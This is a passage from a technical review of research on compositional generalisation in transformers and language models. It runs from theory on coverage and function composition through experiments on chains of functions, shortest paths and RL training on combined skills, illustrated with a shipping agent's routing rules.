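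Kernel models can, however, learn a task in which one component determines which of two others matters, as when the destination determines whether the certified-port rule or the hub rule applies. Whether they learn it depends on the training data. In the hardest version, the determining component alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers. Some models relied on that component alone and got every test case wrong, while others with a different depth or activation function got every case right. Image-recognition networks that Lippl and Stachenfeld trained in the usual way did worse than chance on this version and better than chance on two easier ones.

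Memorisation can also distort a rule that the model has learned correctly. For sums of two values, Lippl and Stachenfeld show that the model's answers on new pairs are m times the right ones, where

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here S measures how strongly the representation encodes single components, and p is the number of values that training pairs with every other value. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is two-thirds, so the model answers 4 instead of the correct 6. With p = 3 it answers about 5.1. In training, the model attributed the rest of the answer to whole pairs, which doesn't help with new pairs. If all the scores shrink by the same factor, the best route stays the best, but a decision that depends on a threshold, such as whether to refuse an order, could change. Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same kind of shrinkage in image networks but did not test large language models.

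### Substituting parts that behave alike

A learner might also generalise by noticing that two pieces of input lead to the same result and swapping one for the other. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) call two pieces functionally k-equivalent if the training data contain at least k contexts in which both occur, and both give the same result in each of those contexts. An input is in the k-coverage of the data if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training input. Their coverage principle is that a learner relying only on these swaps has no basis for answering inputs outside this set.

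A single shared context is weak evidence. In the same shipping training set, only one comparison isolates the effect of hazardous cargo. Orders to Asia take the 20-day route whether or not the cargo is hazardous, because that route includes a certified port anyway. With k = 1, the learner may therefore treat hazardous and ordinary cargo as interchangeable and send hazardous urgent cargo on the 9-day route, which has no certified port. With k = 2, it would not treat them as interchangeable, and the hazardous urgent order would be outside its coverage.

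Chang and colleagues' theorem concerns tasks with two steps,

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃),

where each input has n possible values. For example, a substance and its quantity might determine a hazard class, and the class and destination might then determine the route. If training examples are random, a learner limited to k-coverage needs about

N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

of them to handle all new combinations of steps that it has seen separately, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. With k = 2, doubling n multiplies the data needed by about 4.8 and the number of possible inputs by eight. The learner needs a smaller and smaller share of the possible inputs, but the total still rises steeply. In transformers trained from scratch on random tasks of this form, Chang and colleagues measured an exponent of 2.26, which stayed stable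 as the models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

The task is harder to learn if one input affects the answer in two ways. Suppose the quantity helps determine both the hazard class and which ports are large enough. Bulk fireworks and a small box of batteries may then belong to the same class but need different ports, so only swaps between cargoes of the same quantity are sure to leave the answer unchanged. On such tasks, Chang and colleagues' models did not generalise fully even when training contained nearly all possible combinations. Very long training raised accuracy to 96%, but the models still represented the same intermediate result separately for each value of the shared input.

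These limits apply to learners that only swap fragments. Chang and colleagues describe how learners can also generalise by using a property of a function, such as that the order of its inputs doesn't matter, or by reusing one operation at several steps. They designed their random tasks to exclude both, but tasks in ordinary language often allow them. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, also note that this theory covers new inputs to a fixed task, not new sequences of operations.

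### Composing functions inside a transformer

The model's architecture may prevent it from combining facts even if they are all in its prompt. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, study a model that has to look up one fact and use the result to look up another. Suppose one list in the prompt gives the hazard class of each product, and a second list gives the port for each class. The port for product 23 is then f(g(23)), where g is the first list and f the second. If each list has n entries, Peng and colleagues prove that a single attention layer cannot always answer correctly when

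H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

H is the number of attention heads, units that gather information from the prompt in parallel. Each head outputs d numbers with p bits of precision.

The proof compares two amounts of information. Specifying an arbitrary second list takes n log₂ n bits. Each head passes on only a summary of that list, and the summary does not depend on which entry the first list selects. Together the summaries contain at most H(d + 1)p bits. If that is less than n log₂ n, at least two different lists produce the same summaries, and the layer must give a wrong answer for one of them.

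With 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the summaries hold 12,480 bits, which is too few once the lists have about 1,220 entries. For random lists of 10,000 entries, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 30%. An agent's eight or twenty rules are far fewer than this. Peng and colleagues also note that the argument does not hold for models with several layers, which include nearly all language models in use.

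Writing out intermediate steps helps with this problem. If the model first writes down the hazard class of product 23, the second lookup can start from that text. But Peng and colleagues prove that, for long enough chains of lookups, the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least as fast as √(n/(Hdp)).

Peng and colleagues prove a conditional result for models with any fixed number of layers. Processing a prompt of N tokens once requires only about log N bits of working memory, and most complexity theorists believe that some problems need more. These include Horn satisfiability, which involves applying rules such as "if A and B, then C" until nothing new follows. A policy whose rules trigger other rules has this form. If the theorists are right, no such model can solve every large case in a single pass. Peng and colleagues don't know how large the cases must be, and they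 expect difficulty only when the chain of steps is longer than about log N. Writing out intermediate steps relaxes this limit, since the model can use its own text as extra memory.

Written steps can also reduce the training data required. When Chang and colleagues trained models to produce the intermediate results, the exponent for a three-step task dropped from 2.58 to 1.76. The models also found tasks in which one input acts in two ways easier, but still did not solve them completely. Written steps do not make up for a missing priority order.

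### Exact combination with a Boolean task algebra

If the designers fix how tasks combine, an agent can get combinations exactly right without training on any of them. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that have to reach a goal, such as a particular room on a map. They assume that all tasks share one environment, that each action always has the same effect in the same state, and that tasks differ only in how much reward each goal earns. For each task, the agent learns an extended value function Q(s, g, a), the total reward it will get if it takes action a in state s and then heads for goal g. It can then combine two tasks by simple arithmetic:

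| Combined task | Value |
|---|---|
| Task 1 and task 2 | min(Q₁, Q₂) |
| Task 1 or task 2 | max(Q₁, Q₂) |
| Not task 1 | (Q_all + Q_none) − Q₁ |

Q_all belongs to a task that gives every goal the highest reward it has in any task, and Q_none belongs to a task that gives every goal the lowest. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the results are the optimal values for the combined tasks, so the agent can act on them immediately.

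This works because the agent learns a value for every goal. An ordinary value function reflects only the best goal for one task, so it may contain no information about a goal that satisfies two tasks. The shipping agent has the same problem if it stores only that hazardous cargo takes 26 days and Asia-bound cargo 20. If the six routes are treated as goals, the certified-port task rewards the 14-, 18-, 20- and 26-day routes, and the hub task rewards the 12-, 18- and 20-day routes. Taking the minimum of the two tasks' values for each route leaves the 18- and 20-day routes, the only two that satisfy both rules. With three such tasks, the agent could handle up to 2^(2^3) = 256 different combinations of "and", "or" and "not".

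The urgency rule does not fit this scheme, because it changes the cost of each day of travel as well as which routes are acceptable. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that the method still gave optimal or nearly optimal behaviour in experiments that broke some of their assumptions, such as when actions had random effects. Somebody still has to supply the formula, because the algebra can calculate the answer for "certified port and hub" but cannot determine whether the company meant "and".

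### Rules in ordinary language

Few of these assumptions hold for an agent whose rules are sentences. Most importantly, the composition function is not known, and Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that in language a learner has to discover it. A policy document may state that urgent orders take the fastest route without stating whether they are exempt from the certified-port rule. If the exemption depends on a third condition, training that includes every rule in connected pairs would still not determine what the agent should do.

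The theorems also assume the components have already been identified. An order may mention "drums of solvent" without using the word "hazardous", so the agent has to recognise the condition before it can combine any rules. If it misses the condition, the error looks like a failure of composition. "Urgent" may also mean two days for vaccines and two weeks for furniture. It then fails Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that a word always contribute the same thing, and no single value for it can be added to the rest.

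Outsiders usually cannot check whether a pretrained model's training data meets the theorems' conditions. For rules that appear only in the prompt, it is unclear what the conditions would apply to, because the model has not trained on those rules and its success depends on what it has learned about following and combining instructions in general. The proofs by Wiedemer and colleagues and by Ahuja and Mansouri also assume a perfect fit to the training distribution, and Ahuja and Mansouri's simplified transformer leaves out softmax attention, which most language models use.

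Pretraining can also help in ways the theorems do not account for. A model that has read many safety manuals may assume that a rule about hazardous cargo outranks one about speed, even if the company never trained it on an order that involves both. That guess reflects what companies usually want, so it will often be right, but it will be wrong for a company with an unusual policy.

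## Experiments with small transformers trained from scratch

Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch know every example in its training data, so they can be certain that a combination is new to it. They can also change one property of the data at a time. The tasks are artificial, such as rewriting strings of letters or finding paths through a grid. In most of them, each step works on the output of the previous one, so the tasks resemble applying rules in sequence more than satisfying several rules at once.

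### Chains of known functions

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, gave a 12-layer transformer a string of six symbols and a list of five functions to apply to it in order. Each function was a bijection, here a random one-to-one table that replaces every symbol with another. Each position in the list had four functions of its own plus an identity function, which changes nothing, so there were 5^5 = 3,125 possible chains.

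The model learned either to produce only the final string (the direct format) or to also write out the string after each function (the step-by-step format). The step-by-step model got nearly all 3,125 chains right after training on about 100 of them. The direct model failed on new chains even after training on 2,000. Even with chains of just two bijections, a direct model trained on 500 of the 625 possible pairs could not do the other 125.

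Ramesh and colleagues explain the difference by how many times the model can run. Writing out steps lets the model apply one function at a time, as in the lookups that Peng and colleagues studied, whereas it has to produce a direct answer in a single pass through its layers. If the model applies function F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can compute F followed by G, but to compute G followed by F it needs another copy of F in a layer after G. It would therefore have to learn each function several times. Ramesh and colleagues prove that a transformer with suitable weights can answer directly, but training did not produce those weights. Architecture still matters, since recurrent networks that learned 50 step-by-step chains almost perfectly got at most 29% on new ones.

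The choice of training chains mattered as much as the format. One model was trained only on single functions, with the identity in the other four places. Although it had learned every function and wrote out its steps, it did not generalise to the full set of chains and did worst on those with four or five active functions. Adding ten full chains to its 21 training items brought it close to complete success. This is a warning for people who teach rules one at a time, because learning every part was not enough, but it is also encouraging that the model needed very few examples of combining them.

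Those ten chains did not teach the model to use functions in unfamiliar places. If any of the 21 functions can go anywhere in the list, more than four million chains are possible. Models that had seen each function only in its usual place failed on the rearranged chains. Training on a hundred rearranged examples helped, but no training set in the experiment led to full success, and accuracy fell as more functions were moved from their usual places.

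### Different chains that compute the same function

Direct models had done well in some earlier experiments and failed completely in others. Pruthi and colleagues trace much of this inconsistency to test chains that look new but do nothing new. They call two chains "composition equivalent" if both give the same output for every input in a given set. Three functions on strings can serve as an example: "filter" keeps only the vowels, "mode" returns the most frequent letter, and "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order.

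| Chain | Applied to "banana" | Applied to "pepper" |
|---|---|---|
| filter, mode, sort | aaa, a, a | ee, e, e |
| mode, sort, filter | a, a, a | p, p, nothing |

The chains agree on "banana", whose most frequent letter is a vowel, and disagree on "pepper". A model trained on one chain can therefore get the other right for many strings without working out what the new order does. Similarly, a shipping agent trained on ordinary cargo to Asia can pass a test on hazardous cargo to Asia by ignoring the hazard, because both take the 20-day route.

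To measure the problem, Pruthi and colleagues use the share of test chains with an equivalent in training:

δ = (test chains equivalent to at least one training chain) / (all test chains).

They ran every pair of chains on 1,000 random strings, linked any two that agreed at least 1% of the time, and treated all chains connected by such links as one class. When δ is zero, no class has members in both training and test.

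The main models had three layers and learned chains of two to six functions, chosen from six. Each model was trained on four-fifths of the chains of a given length and tested on the rest. One set of functions consisted of random bijections, and no two chains of these were equivalent. Models that answered directly mastered the training chains but got 0% of the new ones right at every length, while models that worked step by step were nearly perfect.

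When Pruthi and colleagues added an identity function, direct models also became nearly perfect on new chains of the length they had trained on, but almost all of these were training chains with the identity in a different place. A chain of six functions and one identity can be written in seven ways, depending on where the identity goes. If a random 80% of all chains are in training, the chance that none of the other six versions is among them is about 0.2^6, or 0.006%.

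The second set of functions included filter, mode and sort, along with three others that shift letters along the alphabet or join strings. Pruthi and colleagues varied how many of the test chains had an equivalent in training:

| Test chains with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct models on test chains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
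| 100% | 78.2% |

A similar comparison elsewhere in the paper gives 4% and 70% for the two ends of the range. Accuracy was only 10% when half the test chains had an equivalent, so a single equivalent was usually not enough. In the identity-function experiment, models needed to see four or five of the seven versions before they got the others right.

Test scores also depended heavily on the definition of "equivalent". When Pruthi and colleagues linked chains as equivalent only if they agreed on at least 95% of strings, direct models scored 84% on a test that supposedly shared nothing with training. Chains that agreed less often had ended up in both the training and test sets. A developer who removes only exact duplicates from a test could overestimate an agent in the same way.

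One weakness of the string-function experiment is that two of the larger classes differ mainly in their last two functions. Keeping a whole class out of training may therefore also keep out certain endings, which could by itself lower accuracy. The 0% accuracy on random bijections does not have this problem.

### New functions without written steps

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that direct models fail on chains that compute a new function, which seems too general. Ramesh and colleagues also trained direct models on pairs that consisted of one of 25 bijections and one of 25 permutations, which rearrange the six positions. Training on 250 of the 625 pairs was enough for the models to handle all the rest. No two of these pairs compute the same function, so the models cannot have succeeded because the new pairs were equivalent to ones they had trained on. The outputs for strings of six identical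 symbols identify the bijection, and the output for a string of six different symbols then identifies the permutation. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the models' success has to do with the fact that a bijection changes the symbols and a permutation changes their positions, so neither affects how the other works.

Redhardt and colleagues provide further counterexamples, mostly with multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks than transformers. Each task is a weighted sum of a few modules, as in the work of Schug and colleagues, and different combinations always define different tasks. The network receives the input and a description of the task, and must give the output directly. With 16 modules, three to a task, the networks' predictions explained at least 95% of the variation in the outputs of held-out tasks. This held for all six ways of describing a task, such as naming its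 modules in a sentence or giving a few worked examples.

The number of training tasks the networks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks generalised better, even though they had more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising each combination would need exponentially many neurons. Like the proof by Ramesh and colleagues, this shows that a good solution exists but not that training will find it.

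Whether a network succeeds seems to depend on how the parts combine. A network can add up the contributions of several modules at once, much as the shipping agent adds up the scores of a route, but it cannot look up a symbol in a second random table until it has the result from the first. This suggests that an agent could apply rules about separate matters, such as the route and the label on the container, without writing out its reasoning. If the outcome of one rule decides whether another applies, it is safer to have the agent write out the steps.

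### Which positions and pairings the training covers

Written steps did not protect models from gaps in training coverage. Pruthi and colleagues measure how far the test differs from training in where each function appears:

D_pos = (1/k) Σ_j D_KL(P_test(T_j) ‖ P_train(T_j)).

T_j is the function in position j of a chain of length k, and P_test and P_train are the frequencies of each function in that position in the test and training chains. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums P_test × ln(P_test / P_train) over the functions and is zero when the two distributions are the same. A function that comes first in half of the test chains but only 5% of the training chains adds 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05), or about 1.15, to the term for the first position. A similar measure, D_pair, compares how often each pair of functions appears side by side.

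Accuracy fell steadily as D_pos increased, for both direct and step-by-step models. It fell faster on the string functions, where equivalent chains offered shortcuts. Changes in pairings did little harm on random bijections until some pairs were missing from training. Uneven sampling can also leave fewer distinct chains to learn from, so Pruthi and colleagues compared the results with those from the same number of distinct chains, sampled evenly. Uneven coverage still lowered accuracy on the string functions.

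On the string functions, where shortcuts existed, step-by-step models often reached the right final string after writing wrong intermediate ones. This did not happen with random bijections, which had no shortcut. A correct answer at the end of an agent's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the agent combined the rules as the reasoning describes.

In the experiments by Redhardt and colleagues, networks did no worse when a few modules were much more common in training than the rest, but they did noticeably worse when a few were rare. They also did worse when the training tasks fell into groups that shared no modules, as the theorem on connected support predicts.

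In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of coverage in a shortest-path task. An 8-layer transformer receives a start and an end point on a grid map with some connections blocked, and has to write the shortest path as compass directions. They first trained it on long random walks over all the maps, which taught it their layout but left it unable to find any shortest paths. They then trained it on shortest paths from one map.

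Tong and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed while varying how many of the map's points appeared in training and how many destinations each starting point had. They tested the model on other maps. Once 64% of the points appeared in training, success reached about 90% whether each starting point had four destinations or 128, but it levelled off lower with only one or two. When 8% or fewer of the points appeared, adding destinations could not make up for the missing points and sometimes lowered success. If rules behave like points on a map, which is far from certain, a company would do better to train its agent on every rule, each paired with a few others, than on every pairing of a few rules.

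### New maps and longer paths

With good coverage, the model found over 90% of shortest paths on the other maps, as long as the paths were no longer than those in training. It knew the layout of these maps from the random walks, but it had never seen a shortest path on any of them. It did much worse on paths longer than any in training, even on the map it had trained on. Tong and colleagues split each long path into two halves of a familiar length and asked for them separately:

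| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path right | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both halves right when asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path right, among cases with both halves right | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The composition gap, the difference between success on the parts and success on the whole, was about 7 percentage points for the shorter group and 27 for the longer one. Errors on the halves explain little of this gap. In the longer group, the model got 89.3% of single halves right and got both halves right in about 80% of cases. Independent failures would give 79.7% (0.893²), so failures on the two halves were almost independent. The model got the whole path right in only 53% of cases. Joining two correct halves always gives a correct path, so a program that knew a suitable midpoint could have asked the model for each half, joined them and been right in that 80% of cases.

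Sampling ten paths and keeping the shortest raised success, but success still fell as paths got longer. Reinforcement learning never did better than the best ordinary training. More training examples helped if they had the right length. When Tong and colleagues added paths of 32 or 34 steps, equal to about 1% of the training data, success on 30-step paths rose to nearly 90%. Paths of 22 or 24 steps helped little even in larger numbers, and paths of 80 steps made the model worse. An agent that handles orders with two or three conditions might likewise need some examples with eight conditions before anyone relies on it for orders with seven.

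### Inferring the missing parts of a rule

In the experiments described so far, the model knew each function and had to use it in a new chain or on a longer problem. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) ask whether a model can work out a missing part of one function from its relation to others. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and a few actions that lead from one state to another. In one world, the action "right" always undoes the action "left", so a model that sees "left" lead from state 1 to state 2 in training could infer that "right" leads from 2 back to 1. Detkov and Thomson left 5% of the moves out of training, each of which followed from the remaining moves in this way, and never told the models the relation.

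Models were trained on the same two-step paths in two ways. Models that could see the state between the two actions did no better than chance on the held-out moves, unless the actions were copies of each other. For the world with "left" and "right", a larger model, more states and longer training made no difference. Models that saw only the starting state and the two actions, and had to predict where each action led, averaged 96% accuracy on three kinds of relation: actions that undo each other, actions whose order doesn't matter, and pairs of actions that have the same effect as a third action. In the "left" and "right" world, switching from one-step to two-step paths was enough to raise the transformer's accuracy from chance to over 90%.

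Hiding the intermediate state helped here, whereas in the experiments by Ramesh and colleagues, writing it out made generalisation possible. The tasks differ in whether the model knows every function completely. If it does, it only has to apply them in turn, and written steps make that easy. To fill in a missing part of a function, the model has to learn how the functions relate to each other, but if it sees every intermediate state, it can learn each one separately without learning those relations. A company training an agent to apply complete rules may therefore want worked steps, but these may not help the agent fill gaps in its rules.

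Transformers trained on paths of one to eight steps all failed to use one kind of relation, in which repeating an action three, four or five times led back to the starting state. They failed even when the paths were long enough to complete the cycle, and it is unclear why. Small irregularities also made models much worse at inferring relations. In a family tree where every parent had one child, a model could infer "child" from "parent" 99% of the time. With a 10% chance of a second child, the figure fell to 63%, and with a chance of 75% or more, it was at most 3%.

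Some held-out moves could be inferred only from other held-out moves. With two-step training, accuracy was 95% for moves that followed directly from the training data, 49% for those that needed one earlier inference, 15% for those that needed two and 5% for those that needed three. Training on four-step paths raised accuracy on the moves that needed one earlier inference from 49% to 95%. Applying a policy in which one rule triggers another requires the same kind of chained inference.

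Generalisation also came late. In the "left" and "right" world, the transformer got all the training moves right after 1,200 training steps but took about 16,000 to get half of the held-out ones right. Detkov and Thomson compare this with grokking, a long delay between memorising and generalising that Power and colleagues described in 2022. Chang and colleagues' models also needed very long training on their hardest tasks. Pruthi and colleagues stopped training their direct models soon after the models had mastered the training chains, so the 0% on random bijections might have risen with longer training. Accuracy on new chains showed no sign of rising by then, but the same would be true of a model that generalises only after a long delay.

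### Checks on pretrained models

These experiments change one thing at a time, so they are good evidence about causes. If the same model succeeds only when ten more chains are added to its training data, those chains made the difference. Large pretrained models may not respond to the same causes, and three of the groups tested this on a small scale.

Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3-8B to predict the output of short programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems. They chose nine functions, each computed in different ways by six programs, and added four of the six programs to the training data for none, five or all nine of the functions. Accuracy rose substantially when training included other programs for the same function, and only slightly otherwise. Replacing the functions' names with random strings did not change this. Apparently the model often recognised what a program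 computed instead of following its steps. But a few functions improved without training on other programs for the same function, and the programs differed in uncontrolled ways. The fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 depended on equivalent chains in the same way as the small models.

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 mathematics problems per category. On problems about gains, accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when training covered many different sets of operations, and to 74% when it covered fewer sets with more problems for each. On physics problems, accuracy rose from 68% to 77% with more sets and to 74% with more problems per set. The two methods tied on probability, which had only about 200 problems. These results agree with those on maps, though the differences between the methods are small outside the gains category.

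Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned models of up to 4 billion parameters on family relations among 512 people with invented names. Models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" reached 73% accuracy on unseen facts about grandparents, compared with about 1% for models trained on sentences that also named the parent in between. But the first kind of sentence comes close to stating the answer. When they removed the equivalent paths from one of their artificial worlds, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%. The pretrained models never learned to infer "child" from "parent", which is consistent with the results on family trees.

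These models are all small by current standards, and fine-tuning controls only the last part of their training data. Unlike the models trained from scratch, a pretrained model can read an instruction to apply two rules in order, so it may need no examples. Ramesh and colleagues' transformer could learn what a list of functions meant only from examples of such lists, which may be why it needed ten full chains.

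## Training pretrained language models on single rules and on combinations

For a company that wants to train its rules into a model's weights, examples with one condition are the easiest to write and check, and there are only as many kinds of them as there are rules. Several groups have tested whether a pretrained model can combine skills after practising them only one at a time. Mostly it could not do so reliably, but practice on small combinations helped a great deal, even with larger combinations.

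These experiments use two kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at each problem, a program checks them, usually by the final answer alone, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. As in the experiments with small transformers, nearly all the tasks are chains in which one skill works on the output of another.

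### Practising one skill at a time

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared training on single and combined operations on data structures, the lists, trees and tables in which programs store data. A single-operation task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on single operations and another on combined tasks for the same length of time, then tested both on problems up to three times as large as any in training.

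Training on single insertions slightly improved results on combined tasks that only repeated insertions. Training on single operations helped little or not at all on tasks that mixed insertions and deletions, including for OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training on combined tasks clearly improved results on those tasks, and these models did about as well on single operations as models trained only on single operations.

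Combined tasks give the model more practice per example because they contain many operations, but this is unlikely to be the whole reason that training on them works better. The evidence comes from a harder task, building a segment tree, in which the model has to work out results on separate branches and then merge them. All the models were already nearly perfect at the single operations, so more practice on those could hardly have helped. As the trees grew, models trained on single operations quickly fell to almost zero success on whole trees. Models trained on combinations did much better, although their success also dropped sharply with size. He et al. found preliminary signs of the same pattern when models had to call software tools.

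Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, had reached a similar conclusion with functions that transform strings. Their model first learned each function separately by predicting text. They report that reinforcement learning on single functions then made it excellent at those but not at combining them. Reinforcement learning on chains of two functions taught it to handle new pairs and chains longer than any it had practised.

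The skill of combining also transferred to a different task. The model needed the single skills of the new task but no combined examples from it. This suggests that it had learned something general about chaining, such as working out an inner result before using it. If so, a company's combined examples from one set of rules might help with another set, though Yuan and colleagues tested only artificial tasks.

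*OMEGA* (2025) reports much the same results in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often solved more than 69% of problems on those skills, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required two skills together. The exceptions were pairs of closely related skills that the models had practised enough.

Programming gave a better result. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B wrote programs that simulate objects bouncing inside boxes. After reinforcement learning, it solved 60–70% of problems with new combinations of features, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none. *RL Grokking Recipe* offers the explanation that a program can join two simulation modules, whereas a mathematical problem may require new reasoning to connect two skills. This fits the experiments with small transformers, which combined parts more easily if neither part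 changed how the other worked.

### Removing a skill and putting it back

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used the 24 string functions of Yuan and colleagues and examined the training data in more detail. They added ten routing mechanisms, which determine what input each function receives. The third function in a chain might receive only the first function's output, or the first and second outputs joined together. Prompts gave the model, Llama-3.1-8B, an input string and an expression such as f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)) but never defined the functions, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

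Each chain has a signature, which lists the function and routing mechanism used at every step. Kong and colleagues trained models with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and tested them on signatures that appeared in neither stage. Two different signatures may still give the same output for many strings, a problem that Pruthi and colleagues identified. But this cannot have made the tests very easy, because after supervised fine-tuning alone, the model got 91% of familiar two-function chains right but only 30% of new ones.

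In one experiment, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both used only chains of three functions. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on single functions by about 44 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning, so the model had learned the single functions from chains. Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy on new chains of two to eight functions by about 40 points on average.

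Kong and colleagues then trained the same fine-tuned model with equally long runs of reinforcement learning on either single functions or chains of three, and tested each version on new chains of four. The last column shows how often the model would have to apply each function correctly to produce these results if failures were independent.

| Training | New chains of four right | Success per function, if independent |
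|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 4.8% | 47% |
| With reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% | 62% |
| With reinforcement learning on chains of three | 42.6% | 81% |

Most of the difference in the table probably comes from using the functions within a chain rather than from learning the single functions better. Kong and colleagues report that training on chains and training directly on single functions led to the same accuracy on single functions. The model in the middle row had also seen chains of three during supervised fine-tuning, so it was not trained on single functions alone.

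To test the effect of missing skills, Kong and colleagues removed eight of the 24 functions, and every chain that contained them, from the reinforcement learning data. Supervised fine-tuning still included them. Accuracy on chains with these functions fell at every tested length from one to four. Adding the functions back to the reinforcement learning data as isolated examples recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and the gain did not extend well to longer chains. Adding back chains that contained the functions recovered much more. Training for longer, up to 1,000 steps, did not change the order of the results. Adding the isolated examples to the supervised fine-tuning data instead brought almost no improvement.

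Kong and colleagues conclude that knowing the single functions is necessary but not sufficient for combining them. Their results support this for functions the model must recall from memory, since it cannot look up a function it has forgotten. They support it less clearly for rules the model can read in its prompt.

Routing mechanisms followed a similar pattern. Leaving one out of reinforcement learning lowered accuracy on new chains that used it, and adding back short chains with the same mechanism restored most of the lost accuracy. Shorter chains worked better here than longer ones. Kong and colleagues suggest that models can more easily recognise what a routing mechanism does in a simple chain. If this applies to company rules, an exception like "unless the cargo is urgent" is best taught with orders that meet few other conditions.

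### Which combinations belong in which stage

In a further experiment, Kong and colleagues varied how much the chains in supervised fine-tuning overlapped with those in reinforcement learning. The overlap made almost no difference to performance on familiar chains. On new chains, models did best when the two stages had no chains in common and worst when supervised fine-tuning had already covered every chain in reinforcement learning. This suggests that the two stages should use different combinations.

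Covering all the functions in supervised fine-tuning still mattered. When four functions were missing from that stage but present in reinforcement learning, the final model solved 52% of new chains of two instead of 67%, and 36% of new chains of three instead of 55%. Accuracy on familiar chains of three was 96% instead of 98%, so a developer who tested only combinations from the training data would have seen little sign of the problem.

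Kong and colleagues' explanation is that many problems have several valid solutions, but a demonstration usually shows only one, in which the same steps always occur together. A model that imitates it cannot tell which part belongs to which skill. In reinforcement learning, the model tries variations and learns from the reward which ones work.

They describe this effect with a formula. Let E be some step that an attempt may contain, q the share of attempts that contain it, and Δ the difference in success between attempts with and without it. Among successful attempts, the share that contains E is higher than q by

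q(1 − q)Δ / (overall success rate).

Suppose the shipping agent lists every applicable rule before choosing a route in 20% of its attempts. It succeeds in 60% of those attempts and 10% of the others, so its overall success rate is 20%. The formula gives an increase of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.4, so the share of attempts containing the list rises from 20% of all attempts to 60% of the successful ones. Training on the successful attempts therefore makes the agent write the list more often. If the agent never lists the rules, q is zero and training has no examples of the list to reinforce.

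Kong and colleagues also prove, under strong assumptions about how solutions are generated, that the parts a model has recovered can be combined consistently in a new case if training contained every local connection the case requires. An agent could then handle an order with six conditions without having seen all six together. But like the earlier theorems, this result gives no guarantee for a connection absent from training, such as the insurer's clause.

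In a comparison of ordinary models on 643 mathematics problems, a version of Qwen3-4B with more reinforcement learning used a greater variety of short sequences of skills in its solutions than Qwen3-4B did. This is consistent with the paper's account, but the two models may differ in other ways, and a language model helped to decide which skills each solution contained.

### How far practice on small combinations carries

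Practice on pairs is more useful if it also helps with larger groups. According to He and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues studied in 2024 whether smaller models can learn to combine more skills than their training examples do. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained a model on pairs of mathematics problems, in which solving the second required the answer to the first, and tested it on chains of three.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on separate problems | Trained on pairs |
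|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

Training on pairs helped models of every size. But models trained only on separate problems still solved 40–70% of the chains, far better than in the experiments with string functions. This is probably because these problems include instructions in ordinary language for using the earlier answer, and the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics. Models trained on single rules may therefore do better on joint cases when the instructions state how the rules combine.

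The structure of a combination can matter as much as its size. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, the models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with new structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and continued to have trouble when most of the operations were on the right-hand side, as in a − (b × (c + d)). Both examples use four numbers and three operations, so a company that counts only how many rules apply to an order could miss this kind of difference.

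Practice on small combinations may be necessary as well as helpful. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five led to large improvements if supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without any such examples, it led to no improvement, although the models could do each part separately. Yuan and colleagues, however, found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has learned only one at a time. *Select and Improve* acknowledges this apparent conflict.

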